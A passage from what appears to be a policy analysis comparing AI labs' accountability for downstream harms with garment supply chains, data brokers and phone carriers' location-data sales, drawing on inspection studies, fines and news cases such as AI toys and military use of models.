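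This time, Amazon, Walmart and Macy's moved to withdraw two of the toys, according to *Cute Companions or Hidden Hazards?* (2026) on the trade blog toynews-online.biz. Withdrawing a toy protects children, but a shop can do it without knowing whose model is inside, so it puts no direct pressure on the lab. The blog also reports that California will pause sales of chatbot toys for under-16s from 1 January, and Common Dreams' *AI Toys Talking to Kids About Bondage and Weapons Intensifies Demand* (2026) describes campaigners urging other states to ban them. If reputational pressure had fixed the problem in 2025, there would be less demand for such laws.

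### Two military customers

Labs and cloud companies have also faced scrutiny for how armed forces use their technology. In February 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that the US military had used Claude in the January operation that captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. The military had access to Claude through Palantir, which sells data analysis software to governments.

Anthropic wouldn't say whether the military had used Claude in any particular operation, but said all uses had to follow its policies. Axios then reported a US official's claim that Anthropic had asked Palantir whether the military had used Claude in the raid. Anthropic denied raising concerns with its partners about specific operations. Either way, the public learned about the raid from journalists' sources and couldn't check what the model had done.

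Palantir is well known and controversial itself, yet much of the coverage centred on Anthropic. This fits the teddy bear case, in which the lab's name was more newsworthy. It is less clear whether the attention made anyone more careful. The report came during Anthropic's dispute with the government over military use of its models, and other labs could conclude from that dispute that having no restrictions is safer.

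Microsoft's problem was simpler because it sold directly to the customer. In August 2025, the Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft had said in May that it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. After the Guardian's report, it ordered another review. In September it said it had found evidence supporting parts of the report and had cut off some storage and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

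Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, thanked the Guardian for its reporting, which drew on information that Microsoft couldn't get itself because of its promises about customers' privacy. The case is unusually clear evidence that publicity can change what a technology company does, even when the victims aren't its customers. Protests by Microsoft's own employees had added to the pressure. But Microsoft had stored the recordings without knowing what they were, and it took reporters with inside sources to find out.

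| Case | Who revealed it | Who got most of the attention | Who acted | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumma, 2025 | A consumer group | OpenAI and FoloToy | OpenAI and FoloToy | One toymaker lost its access, and its toys improved |
| Claude and the Maduro raid, 2026 | Journalists | Anthropic | Nobody, over the raid itself | No announced change |
| Azure and Unit 8200, 2025 | Journalists | Microsoft | Microsoft | One military unit lost some services |

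OpenAI and Microsoft each dealt with the customer in the news. That costs less than changing how they vet or monitor their other customers, and it may be enough to end the coverage. A lab that expects to act only after a scandal has less reason to pay for safeguards in advance.

### Harm that never makes the news

These cases came to public attention partly because there was a famous supplier to name, so they may overstate how often blame reaches one. A bear running on an unknown company's model might have received less coverage, or none.

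Press coverage can make harms seem easier to trace to an AI lab than they are. Suppose people notice 200 harms involving AI products in a year, and somebody can identify the lab that made the model in 40 of them, or 20%. Journalists cover 10 of those 40, because a well-known lab makes a good story, but only 2 of the other 160. Newspaper readers would see 12 cases, 10 of them traced to a lab, and might conclude that 83% of harms can be traced.

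The count also leaves out harm that goes unreported because nobody notices it. PIRG found Kumma's answers because its researchers were looking for them, in conversations that lasted up to an hour. A small child who heard the same things might not have realised anything was wrong, and a parent in another room might never have known.

Systematic testing gives a better idea of how common the failures are. Common Sense Media (2026), a non-profit that reviews products for families, reported in January that 27% of the answers from AI toys were unsuitable for children, including some about self-harm and drugs. All the toys it tested had safeguards for sensitive topics. The result suggests that the problem went well beyond one bear, but the 27% isn't an estimate of what happens in an ordinary home, because the testers may have asked harder questions than most children would.

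Counting actual harm would require a random sample of real conversations, including those nobody complained about. Toymakers and labs that keep conversation records may be able to draw one, but outsiders don't have those records.

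## What contract manufacturing shows about brands and distant suppliers

Inspectors visit every Cambodian factory that exports clothes, whether or not anyone has complained about it, so outsiders have the kind of records that they lack for AI. Most of these factories make clothes for foreign companies that don't own them. Shoppers know the brand but not the factory, so the records show whether a company with a reputation to protect will improve conditions at a supplier the public has never heard of.

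### Inspections with and without publicity

The International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, set up Better Factories Cambodia in 2001. Cambodia's government lets a garment factory export only if it takes part in the programme. Teams of at least two inspectors arrive unannounced every six to eight months, collect pay slips, interview workers away from the factory and check about 400 items, from overtime pay to fire exits. If the factory agrees, foreign buyers can read its report for a modest fee.

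In its early years the programme also published the names of factories that broke the rules. It stopped in November 2006 and resumed online in March 2014. Inspections continued in between, so researchers can study what publicity adds to them. They can also study the effect of the buyer by comparing factories that supply famous brands with those that supply little-known retailers.

### Who the factory sews for

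*Labor Standard Compliance and the Role of Buyers* (Oka, 2010) uses 1,230 inspections of 344 factories between 2006 and 2008. For most of that period, the Cambodian programme was not naming anyone. Oka judged how much buyers worried about their reputation by the schemes they had joined. The buyers Oka classed as most worried had joined the Cambodian programme and also the Fair Labor Association or the Ethical Trading Initiative, which charge high fees and expect members to report on their suppliers. All were brands that had already suffered bad publicity. A middle group, mostly large retailers, had joined only the Cambodian programme. The rest, mostly smaller retailers, had joined none of the three.

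The average inspection found about 38 failures. After allowing for a factory's size, age, owners and unions, Oka found about 13 fewer failures at factories that supplied at least one of the most worried brands. Having a single buyer from the middle group made no consistent difference, but each additional one was associated with about three fewer failures. Results were also better on matters that rarely make headlines, including workers' freedom to form a union.

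Oka's interviews show how a brand can change the way a factory treats its workers. In 2006 an American labour rights group found that one factory had about 1,000 workers, a quarter of its staff, on repeated contracts of two or three months, which deprived them of maternity leave and other benefits. The managers wouldn't change this until Adidas, their main customer, gave them a month to do so or lose its orders. They then agreed to move most of these workers to permanent contracts. Gap bought up to 70% of some factories' output and had a local representative who tried to settle problems before they reached a newspaper.

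Campaigners can't appeal to foreign brands over every grievance. A union leader told Oka that doing so was slow and expensive, and that only unions with English speakers and foreign contacts could do it. Nobody Oka interviewed described the little-known retailers as helpful. These retailers often bought through agents, and *Channels of buyer influence and labor standard compliance* found worse conditions where buyers did so. It also found no evidence that fear of punishment explained the differences between factories, so Adidas's ultimatum may be less typical than Gap's regular contact.

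The 13 fewer failures probably overstate the brands' effect on factories. Brands inspect a factory before placing an order, so some factories may have won famous customers because they were already well run. *Does Better Labour Standard Compliance Pay?* found that factories needed good conditions to win orders from reputation-conscious buyers, but that good conditions weren't enough. Some of this selection is still reputational pressure, though. One manager told Oka that the factory kept improving conditions to attract more buyers.

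Brands also undermined their own standards by pushing down prices. Another manager said the price of a pair of trousers had stayed at $10 for three years while the cost of making them rose from $6 to $8 or $9. "No compliance, no orders," a manager said, but suppliers got no reward for better compliance.

### When the naming stopped

In *Public Disclosure, Reputation Sensitivity, and Labor Law Compliance*, Ang, Brown and colleagues (2012) used 1,154 inspections between 2001 and 2008 to study the end of public naming. They counted a buyer as reputation-sensitive if it took part in the Cambodian programme and published reports or a website about its social responsibility. Suppliers to such buyers were about 4 percentage points more likely to meet any given standard.

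At first sight, publicity seems to have made things worse.

| Inspection | Standards met while the programme named factories | Standards met after it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| First | 82.5% | 88.3% |
| Second | 84.8% | 88.4% |
| Third | 86.2% | 89.2% |

Factories improved more slowly after the naming stopped. Between the first and second inspections, the average score rose by 2.3 percentage points under naming and by 0.1 points without it. Scores were still higher after the naming stopped, but factories had been improving for years and newcomers started from a better level.

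Ang and colleagues therefore looked at how often a factory met a standard for the first time. This rate always falls after the first inspection, because factories get credit at that inspection for everything they already do properly. In the year around the change, the rate fell by about 50 percentage points between the first and second inspections without naming, and by about 22 points with naming. By the third inspection, naming made no clear difference.

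After the publicity ended, factories with a reputation-sensitive buyer kept improving, though more slowly. Factories without one got worse but remained better than when they started. Brands' attention seems to have partly replaced public attention, and publicity mattered most for factories without a reputation-sensitive buyer.

Ang and colleagues attribute this to the industry's shared reputation. A factory with no famous customer benefits from Cambodia's good reputation without earning it, much as a careless lab benefits when the public trusts AI in general. Publishing the factory's own failures makes it harder to benefit this way. They also suggest that some factories kept their improvements because treating workers better had raised productivity.

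The evidence has two weaknesses. Factories that entered the programme later had less room to improve, which would slow their progress with or without publicity. Because the naming of factories ended for all of them at once, anything else that changed in late 2006 could also have contributed to the slowdown.

### When the naming resumed

The second change, in 2014, allowed a better test because the programme publicised some failures more than others. It published every factory's results online for 21 critical issues, such as child labour, locked emergency exits and unpaid overtime. It also listed the worst factories, those whose average across 52 issues was more than two standard deviations below the norm.

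Robertson (2019), in *Lights On*, compared the 21 issues with everything else inspectors checked in the same factories. A slump in orders or a new manager would probably affect both sets of issues, so publicity is a more likely cause of a gap that opened after 2014. Compliance on the 21 issues rose by 2.6 percentage points relative to the others. The programme's own count of violations on these issues fell from 281 to 196.

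The gain was only relative, because average compliance fell from 92.0% in 2014 to 88.6% in 2017. Factories may have moved money and attention from the unpublished issues to the published ones. The timing is also imperfect, since the trend for fire drills and emergency exits turned upward in the third quarter of 2013, a little before the new policy officially began. That may be because factories already knew the policy was coming.

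Listing the worst factories didn't improve their compliance, which fell by 3.6 percentage points relative to the rest. Part of that fall may come from how the groups were chosen, since factories were listed for scoring badly. Robertson (2020), the journal version of *Lights On*, says only that these factories did not improve relative to others. Many were small and resembled factories that had gone out of business, and Robertson thinks they lacked the means to improve. Among the worst factories, those with a reputation-sensitive buyer did much better than those without. This could mean that such buyers help struggling suppliers, or that they avoid suppliers that are unlikely to improve.

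*Working Conditions, Transparency, and Compliance in Global Value Chains* (Robertson, 2019) reports that compliance also improved in Jordan's garment industry after inspectors began publishing results.

All these results depend on inspectors' scores, which factories can learn to manipulate, but there is some evidence that the inspections also changed working life. In a field experiment in Cambodia, Antolin, Babbitt and colleagues (2020, *Is Social Compliance Win-Win for Workers and Firms?*) estimated that the programme cut the working week by 5.8 hours, from an average of 64.

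### Nike's contractors in Indonesia

In the early 1990s, activists accused Nike of exploiting workers in Indonesia, and American newspapers and television reported the accusations. In *Multinationals and Anti-Sweatshop Activism*, Harrison and Scorse (2010) compared wages at foreign-owned and exporting factories in the targeted industries and regions before and after the campaigns. They found large wage increases and no significant loss of jobs, though profits and investment fell and smaller factories were more likely to close.

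An earlier version of the study, *Improving the Conditions of Workers?* (Harrison and Scorse, 2005), reports that an unskilled worker at an exporter of textiles, clothes or shoes earned $623 in 1990, $201 less than at exporters in other industries. By 1996 the gap had shrunk to $19. After allowing for other influences, the paper finds that wages at foreign-owned and exporting plants in the targeted districts grew 20–25% more than at similar plants in the same industries elsewhere. *Moving Up or Moving Out?* (Harrison and Scorse, 2004), a still earlier version, compared the targeted industries with other industries and put the extra growth at 10–20%. Growth at the surviving factories made up for the jobs lost in closures.

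By contrast, wages at local factories that made clothes and shoes for Indonesians rose slightly less than wages at local factories in other industries.

Indonesia also more than doubled its minimum wage in real terms over the same period, after the United States threatened to withdraw trade privileges. This allows a rough comparison between public pressure and law. The higher minimum raised wages by about 25% across manufacturing, including at factories with no brand whose reputation was at risk, but it also cut unskilled employment by as much as 10 percentage points. Many firms ignored it. In 1995, fewer than 40% of Indonesian-owned firms paid unskilled workers an average wage above the legal minimum, compared with 70% of foreign-owned firms.

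The campaigns succeeded partly because their demands were cheap to meet. Factory labour made up only about 4% of the cost of a $90 Nike shoe, so the company could absorb a large pay rise. Harrison and Scorse warn that campaigns may achieve less in industries with thin profits and no recognisable brands.

The Indonesian studies can't separate the effect of the brands from that of the publicity, because activists chose their targets for their famous names.

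### After Rana Plaza

In 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed, killing 1,134 garment workers. The government and foreign buyers then introduced reforms under intense public scrutiny. In *The Effects of International Scrutiny on Manufacturing Workers*, Bossavie, Cho and Heath (2020) studied whether workers ended up better off. They explain on VoxEU that they used labour surveys from 2003 to 2016 to compare garment workers with workers in a mix of other industries that had followed similar trends.

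Public attention improved the working conditions people were watching, and at first women's wages rose too. But Bossavie and colleagues found that by 2016 women's wages were 20% lower because of the reforms, and there were signs that fewer women had contracts. Employers seem to have recovered the cost of better conditions, such as sick leave, by cutting the pay of women who earned more than the legal minimum.

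In *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law*, Boudreau directly tested what buyers can achieve. After the collapse, Bangladesh required factories to have safety committees of workers and managers, and many large buyers promised to enforce the rule. Boudreau worked with 29 of these buyers, including Walmart and Target, and 84 of their suppliers. In half of the factories, chosen at random, the buyers briefly trained the committees and then checked on them for six months through reports, phone calls and visits. The other half had to wait. The random selection avoids a problem with Oka's results, which is that good factories may attract good buyers.

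| What Boudreau measured | Result in the first months |
|---|---|
| Obeying the law on committees | Improved by 0.22 standard deviations |
| Physical safety and awareness of it | Improved by 0.16 standard deviations |
| Share of workers visiting the factory clinic | Fell by 15–16% |
| Injuries in the official register | Rose slightly, mostly minor ones |
| Wages and employment | No sign of harm |
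| Job satisfaction | Fell slightly |

The rise in recorded injuries is probably a good sign, since a stronger committee encourages people to report them. Four or five months later, job satisfaction had recovered and factories were still obeying the law more closely, but the difference in physical safety was no longer statistically significant.

Nearly all the benefit went to well-managed factories. In badly managed ones, safety didn't improve and workers became less satisfied. The trial was too small to show whether committees prevent deaths or severe injuries, which were the reason for the reforms. It also tested enforcement only by buyers that had already promised to act, so it doesn't show how much bad publicity it takes for a company to make such a promise.

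Boudreau cites two other studies about what suppliers can lose. Amengual and Distelhorst (2019) found that factories supplying Gap improved after failing an audit if Gap also threatened to cut their orders. Alfaro-Ureña and colleagues (2021) found that multinationals' labour standards reduced sales and employment at their suppliers in Costa Rica but raised the earnings of the suppliers' workers.

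### When the supplier is the lab

When a lab sells a model to a software company for a white-label product, the product carries the software company's name. The software company is therefore in the position of a clothing brand such as Adidas, and the lab is in the position of the factory that supplies it.

On this reading, the evidence supports the argument that business buyers keep labs careful. Famous buyers get better conduct from suppliers the public can't see, even when nobody publishes the suppliers' failures. But Adidas was its supplier's main customer and could have bought its clothes from hundreds of other Cambodian factories. Only a few labs make frontier models, and no customer is as important to Anthropic as Adidas was to that factory. An obscure software company also has little reputation to protect, like the small retailers in Oka's study, whose suppliers had the worst conditions.

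Several moderately worried customers may still have some influence together. In Oka's data, how many such buyers a supplier had mattered more than whether it had any. A lab that loses five cautious customers over the same weakness has more reason to fix it than a lab that loses one.

### When the lab has the famous name

In other cases the lab's reputation is at risk, as OpenAI's was when a teddy bear talked about sex with the researchers testing it. The lab then has to supervise the companies it sells to, as a brand supervises its factories, but those companies pay the lab, whereas a brand pays its factories. A brand that drops a factory can still sell clothes if it finds another supplier, while a lab that turns away a customer loses the fees. This may help explain why brands inspect factories before ordering, but most of the labs that PIRG tested asked new developers almost nothing.

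A lab can punish a customer faster than a brand can punish a factory. Adidas gave its supplier a month, whereas a lab can close an account immediately, and any product that depends on its model stops working until the developer finds another. This threat is serious, but it may not deter a developer for long if they can switch models within weeks, just as a factory may replace a strict brand with a less demanding one.

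It is harder for an AI lab to inspect its customers' products than for a brand to inspect a factory. A factory inspector can try the fire exits and talk to the workers. A lab that hosts its own model may see every request, which is far more than an inspector learns from a visit every eight months, but it doesn't necessarily see the finished product, the product's other filters or the user's age. If a customer runs a downloaded copy of the model, the lab sees nothing. The number of customers also makes inspection harder, since Anthropic has millions and the Cambodian programme covers only about 300 exporting factories.

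Even in Cambodia, the inspectors check exporting factories but not the subcontractors that some of these factories use, where conditions are reportedly worse. An AI lab has a similar gap in its monitoring when a customer resells access to its model.

Unlike a clothing brand, an AI lab can build safeguards into what it sells. Adidas can't send a factory better managers along with an order, and the badly managed factories that Boudreau studied didn't improve when buyers told them to. A small software company that knows nothing about safety still gets the safeguards in the lab's model unless it removes them. Pressure on a lab could therefore help even customers who would never have added safeguards themselves.

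| Finding from the garment industry | Does it apply to AI? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Famous buyers get better conduct from unknown suppliers | Partly | Few buyers matter as much to a lab as Adidas did to its supplier |
| Publicity improves suppliers that have no famous buyer | Yes, if outsiders can identify the supplier | The effect doesn't depend on which company pays the other |
| Firms concentrate on the failures that get published | Yes | A lab can also work on the tests that customers see |
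| Badly run firms don't improve under pressure | Only partly | The lab can do some of the work for them |
| Campaigns raise wages without reducing employment | No | This depended on cheap labour and growing demand for clothes and shoes |

Publicity in Cambodia also had legal backing. A factory that refused inspectors entry would have lost its right to export, and the programme knew which buyers each factory supplied. PIRG could buy a talking bear and test it, but it had no right to find out which lab's model the bear used.

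## What data brokerage shows about firms the public does not know

A parent can buy a talking toy bear and test it by asking it questions, but most people have never dealt with the companies that trade in their personal information, and few could name one. Under California law, a company is a data broker if it knowingly collects and sells personal information about people with whom it has no direct relationship. Data brokers sell to businesses such as lenders, insurers and advertisers.

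A data broker that sells wrong addresses will lose customers, but it may not lose any for selling a correct address to a stalker, because the victim never bought anything from it and probably doesn't know its name. Data brokerage is therefore one place to see how companies treat people who aren't their customers.

### How the data travels

In December 2012 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered nine data brokers to explain their business. Pfeifle lists them in *FTC Calls for Legislative Action to Regulate Data Brokers*. Some, such as eBureau and Rapleaf, were little known to the public even then. In *Data Brokers: A Call for Transparency and Accountability*, the FTC (2014) found that brokers typically obtained and shared information without people's knowledge. The law firm Hunton notes in its summary that the brokers held billions of pieces of data covering almost every US consumer and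 shared data with each other.

This sharing makes mistakes and abuses hard to trace. Suppose a shop sells its customer list to one broker, which sells it to a second, which sells it to a third. A customer who finds an error in the third broker's file would have to work back through all three brokers to reach the shop, and she may not have heard of any of those brokers.

The FTC asked Congress for a law to make the trade more visible. It also wanted brokers to take "reasonable precautions" against unlawful discrimination by companies further down the chain, according to a summary published by Mondaq. Congress has still not passed a general law of that kind. California has gone further than most states. It requires brokers to register, which gives researchers there a list of companies to test.

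### Writing to 454 brokers

Californians can ask a data broker what data it holds on them, and the broker has 45 days to answer. In *Consumer Beware! Exploring Data Brokers' CCPA Compliance*, van Kempen, Bagayatkar and colleagues (2025) tested this with one researcher's real details. The researcher managed to send requests to 454 of the 543 registered brokers. Of those, 195 (43%) never answered, and only 51.5% answered on time.

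Most of the excluded brokers were duplicate entries, but the researchers also left out 29 whose own failings, such as a website that was down or emails that bounced, made a request impossible or unreasonable. Counting those 29 as failures too lowers the share that answered from 57% to 54%.

The paper also lists response rates from earlier studies, some of which covered companies that the public knows much better.

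| Companies | When researchers asked | Number contacted | Share that answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered data brokers | 2024–25 | 454 | 57% |
| Web tracking services | 2018 | 36 | 58% |
| People-search websites | 2024 | 20 | 82–100% |
| Smartphone apps | 2023 | 109 | 81% |
| Popular websites (four studies) | 2018–21 | 40 to 317 | 71–93% |

The table leaves out studies that began before 2018, and one in which the researchers offered only an IP address as proof of identity.

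Companies that deal with the public answered more often. The people-search websites are the closest comparison because they are brokers too, but they sell to ordinary people and often appear near the top of the results when somebody searches for a name. However, there were only 20 of them, and the other comparisons are loose. European law, which is stricter in some ways, covered the tracking services and the popular websites. Several of the studies also chose websites that already held the researchers' data, whereas only 22 brokers sent any information about the Californian researcher. Some of the other brokers may not have replied because they had nothing to report.

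van Kempen, Jhunjhunwala and colleagues (2026), in *Let My Data Go*, turned to requests to delete data or stop selling it. This time they invented two Californians. Only 97 of 322 brokers reported back on a deletion request, so 70% did not. That overstates the silence somewhat, because some brokers probably regard the "thank you" page on their website as an answer. Of the 358 brokers that received a request to stop selling data, 22% demanded proof of identity, which the law forbids.

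About eight brokers said they had deleted data about a man who never existed. Three started sending marketing emails to the invented people, and one attached a sample of its records that included information about real people. The study couldn't test whether brokers delete real data when they say they have, because it used invented people.

Brokers must also publish how many requests they receive. Gueorguieva, King and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Without Remedy*, checked all 522 brokers registered in 2025 and found that 9% fully met this requirement and 45% published no figures. California has no fine for failing to publish them.

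Obscurity may explain some of this. In a sample of 250 brokers, 55% of those that received few requests failed to let people exercise all their legal rights, compared with 18% of those that received many. Brokers may behave better when they hear from the public, or brokers that make requests difficult may receive fewer of them. Gueorguieva and colleagues also found that subsidiaries of larger companies were more likely to publish figures, though the result was barely statistically significant. A parent company may have a reputation to protect, or it may have more lawyers.

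Famous companies break these rules too. In March 2026 California's privacy regulator fined Ford $375,703 for demanding proof of identity from people who wanted it to stop selling their data. Many brokers make the same demand. So being well known makes a company only somewhat more likely to comply, if at all.

### What changed when the state collected the requests

California has since made deletion much easier. In January 2026 it opened a website where residents can send a single deletion request to every registered broker (The Markup, *How Californians can use a new state website*, 2026). Brokers have had to act on these requests since 1 August.

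More than 550,000 people had signed up by early October, according to the state privacy regulator's *DROP FAQ* (CalPrivacy, 2026). For 70% of them, at least 100 of the more than 650 brokers had reported deleting data. Brokers now had to report back to the state's system on each record they processed, although the public knew their names no better than before.

The figures still depend on the brokers' honesty. In *Accuracy of Data Broker Registration Information* (2026), the regulator CalPrivacy says it has caught brokers filing false details about themselves, which carries a fine of $200 a day. Such fines are small. Law360's *Calif. Privacy Agency Keeps Regulatory Heat On Data Brokers* reports that a Virginia broker agreed to pay $36,400 for failing to register on time, equal to 182 days at that rate.

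### Phone companies and their customers' locations

A mobile phone regularly contacts the nearest mast, so the phone company, or carrier, knows roughly where its customer is. Until 2019 the four largest US carriers (AT&T, Verizon, T-Mobile and Sprint) sold this information. Much of the trade was useful, for example to breakdown services that needed to find a customer's car.

The carriers rarely dealt with the breakdown service themselves. They sold through aggregators, companies that bought access from several carriers and resold it. The law required carriers to protect customers' locations, and they tried to do so with contracts:

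1. The carrier gave an aggregator access on condition that the phone's owner had consented.
2. The aggregator sold access to a service provider, or to another reseller, on the same condition.
3. The company at the end of the chain had to ask the phone's owner for consent. If its customers were police officers, it had to ask them for a warrant or similar authority.

Only the carrier among these companies already had a relationship with the phone's owner, but it left a company the owner might never have heard of to ask for consent. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US phone companies, later said that each carrier had tried to "offload" its duty to obtain consent. The Record quotes the agency as saying that in many cases nobody obtained valid consent.

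AI labs use much the same arrangement. A lab forbids certain uses in its terms, and a software company that accepts those terms is then responsible for its own customers.

Such a chain can fail even if most of the companies in it are honest. Suppose a carrier's data reaches 50 companies, and each has a 2% chance of not checking for consent. The chance that at least one doesn't check is then 64%, and anybody who wants to track a phone secretly will look for that one. Anthropic has about 11,900 large customers. If each had the same 2% chance of ignoring a rule, some almost certainly would.

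### Two exposures and a slow retreat

In May 2018 the New York Times reported on Securus, a prison phone company that also let police officers look up the location of almost any mobile phone. Officers had to upload a warrant or similar document. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *FCC v. AT&T, Inc* (2026), reports said that a Missouri sheriff got locations after uploading "utterly irrelevant materials". Securus had no contract with the carriers for this and got the data from 3Cinteractive, which got it from LocationSmart, an aggregator.

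Senator Ron Wyden demanded answers from the carriers, and in June 2018 they announced that they would stop selling phone locations to aggregators. But some sales continued, and in January 2019 a reporter for the news site Motherboard paid a bounty hunter $300 to find a phone on T-Mobile's network. The location had gone from T-Mobile to the aggregator Zumigo, then to a company called Microbilt, and then to the bounty hunter. After this second scandal the carriers promised to end the remaining sales, and they did so during 2019.

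The carriers delayed partly because ending the sales would also hurt people. AT&T pointed to emergency medical alerts that depended on location data. But the carriers could have checked consent more carefully while they wound the programmes down. Bloomberg Law's *T-Mobile, Sprint Can't Shake $92 Million Location Data Fine* (2025) reports that a court found T-Mobile and Sprint kept selling the data for some time without new safeguards. Neither company denied that others in the chain had failed to get consent.

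Customers also had little power to make the carriers act faster. All four big carriers sold location data, so a customer angry with one couldn't switch to a large rival that didn't.

### Six years to a fine

The FCC fined the four carriers a total of about $196 million in April 2024, almost six years after the Securus story. AT&T objected that its fine "unfairly holds us responsible for another company's violation" of a contract, an argument a lab could make about any developer who broke its terms.

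| Carrier | Fine | Appeals court ruling, 2025 | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-Mobile | Over $80 million | For the FCC | Supreme Court petition pending |
| Sprint, now part of T-Mobile | Over $12 million | For the FCC | Supreme Court petition pending |
| AT&T | About $57 million | For AT&T | Supreme Court reversed the ruling; AT&T wants a refund |
| Verizon | About $47 million | For the FCC | Supreme Court upheld the ruling and refused a rehearing |

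AT&T and Verizon argued that they had a right to a jury. In June 2026 the Supreme Court disagreed, eight to one, because an FCC order of this kind doesn't oblige a company to pay. If the company refuses, the Justice Department has five years to sue, and it must then prove the whole case to a jury. The Associated Press points out in *Supreme Court sides with Trump administration on federal regulation of telecom companies* (2026) that the carriers won a concession even though they lost the case.

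The carriers had already paid their fines, and all of them asked for refunds (Broadband Breakfast, *AT&T Seeking Refund on FCC Location Data Fine*, 2026). The Supreme Court rejected Verizon's request in August (Betz, *Supreme Court rejects Verizon effort to get $46.9M FCC fine refund*, 2026). In September the FCC opposed AT&T's request (Neenan, *FCC Not Interested in $57 Million Refund for AT&T*, 2026). The justices were due to discuss the T-Mobile and Sprint petition on 4 December 2026 (docket for *Sprint Corporation v. Federal Communications Commission*, 2026).

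The carriers argued that an FCC order harms a company's reputation even when no money is at stake, so the company should get a jury first. The justices replied that any lawsuit can bring bad press. Lawyers will use whatever argument might help, so this is modest evidence that the carriers worried about their reputations. But the ruling makes publicity more important. Until the government wins in front of a jury, the accusation can hurt a company that refuses to pay only through the reactions of customers and investors.

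The FCC's method of calculating the fines could also matter for AI. It counted a separate violation for each company that still had access to the data. In their *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), Sprint and T-Mobile argue that each made a single decision, to keep a "beneficial" programme running temporarily, and that the law caps the penalty for that at $1 million before adjustment for inflation. If the FCC's method stands, a supplier with 80 resellers would risk a much larger fine than one with eight, and would have a good reason to keep count of them.

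### General Motors

In March 2024 the New York Times reported that General Motors had been giving details of its customers' driving to two brokers, LexisNexis and Verisk. The carmaker, which had sold the data without its customers' consent, ended the arrangement within weeks. Gueorguieva and colleagues write that the brokers had used the data to produce risk scores for insurers, and that numerous drivers had lost cover or paid more as a result. General Motors later settled with the FTC and can't sell individual customers' data for five years.

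Drivers notice when their premiums go up, but they have no obvious reason to blame the car. The link came to light partly because US law lets people see the files that companies like LexisNexis hold on them for insurers. One driver asked for his file and found a record of his trips, with General Motors listed as the source. He might never have known if LexisNexis had ignored him, as 43% of brokers ignored van Kempen and colleagues.

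General Motors also had an easier decision than the carriers. It dealt with two brokers, while dozens of companies used the carriers' data, some of them for emergencies. Drivers who disliked what General Motors had done could buy their next car from another company, although other carmakers shared data too. Two cases are too few to show which difference mattered most.

### Who felt the pressure

In both scandals, most of the pressure fell on the well-known companies. Senators wrote to the carriers, the FCC fined the carriers, and the FTC settled with General Motors. LocationSmart, Zumigo and Microbilt got some bad press, but most people who read about them had never been their customers, so they couldn't take their business elsewhere.

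The carriers' case makes this pattern look stronger than it is, because the FCC regulates phone companies but has no similar power over most of the businesses that bought the data. *DC Circuit Affirms FCC Privacy Authorities in Location Data Action Against Sprint/T-Mobile* (2025), from the privacy group EPIC, describes the violation as inadequate oversight of aggregators, so the FCC was punishing the carriers for failing to control companies it couldn't easily punish directly.

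Reputational pressure still reached the unknown brokers, because their well-known suppliers cut them off. When General Motors stopped sending data, neither broker could keep scoring GM drivers on new trips, whether or not it cared about its own reputation. This only works on brokers that depend on a well-known source. Brokers that gather data from public records or buy it from other brokers don't have such a supplier.

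### Where the comparison with AI fails

Many customers buy from data brokers to do things that harm other people. The bounty hunter's client wanted to find a phone without its owner's knowledge, and an insurer may want to charge a risky driver more. A broker that insisted on consent would lose some of those sales. But an accounting software company gains nothing when a model misreads a tax deadline, so the record of data brokers is a poor guide to how labs treat harm to their buyers. It is more relevant to harm to third parties, where a safeguard may lose the lab a customer while protecting people who would never buy from it.

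Labs are also far better known than brokers. OpenAI and Anthropic are more like T-Mobile and the other carriers in the location trade, which are famous but whose product passes through companies the public has never heard of. The carriers' conduct is therefore a better guide to how labs will behave than the brokers' conduct. It suggests that a lab will respond to a scandal, but perhaps with a promise it keeps only months later, after a second scandal.

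A lab that hosts its model can supervise its customers better than a carrier could. A carrier can't tell from a request for a phone's location whether the owner has agreed. But a request to write a letter from the tax office asking a pensioner for her savings is suspicious in itself, and a lab that can read it doesn't have to rely on the software company's word. If the lab has published the model's weights, it has even less control than a carrier, because it can't shut off downloaded copies the way T-Mobile could stop sending new locations.

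| Who sells the AI | Is the seller like a data broker? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A cloud platform | No | Buyers know both the cloud and the lab |
| A well-known software company | No | Its own customers can leave |
| A company that resells several labs' models to developers | Partly | Developers know it, but their users may not, as with a location aggregator |
| An obscure white-label app | Partly | Its users chose it and can leave, but people they harm can't |
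| A company running a downloaded model with the safeguards removed | Often | Some customers come because the safeguards are gone, and the lab can't cut it off |
| An unofficial reseller | Yes | It has little reputation to lose, and some buyers may want to avoid the lab's checks |

A lab can close an unofficial reseller's accounts, but the reseller may open new ones under another name. Some data brokers may also use several names. Gueorguieva and colleagues found brokers in different states that didn't mention each other but had identical privacy policies, contact details or request figures, and suspect that some of them are the same business.

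## Whether audits can replace public attention

A reseller that trades under several names has little reputation to lose, but an auditor who sees its accounts can still find out which models it sells and who buys them. If somebody with the power to act reads the auditor's report, the public doesn't need to know that the reseller exists. Many industries rely on private auditors for this kind of inspection, with mixed results that depend largely on who hires them.

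### Why a lenient auditor gets more work

In many of these markets, the company being audited chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor who reports a fault may lose that client. Reputation can then encourage auditors to overlook faults, because being known as lenient may win them other clients.

Credit ratings show the same pattern. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by companies had more business at stake.

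The best test of audits as a remedy comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, the state has required plants that could pollute heavily to send its regulator a yearly audit. Each plant hired its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure the plant's air and water pollution.

The rules required auditors to requalify every two years and barred them from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. The regulator could strike off an auditor for a false report and close a plant that filed no report. But plants paid about $480 for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about $800, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

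### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to try a different system on 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities. For 2009 and 2010, they put 233 plants, chosen at random, under new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

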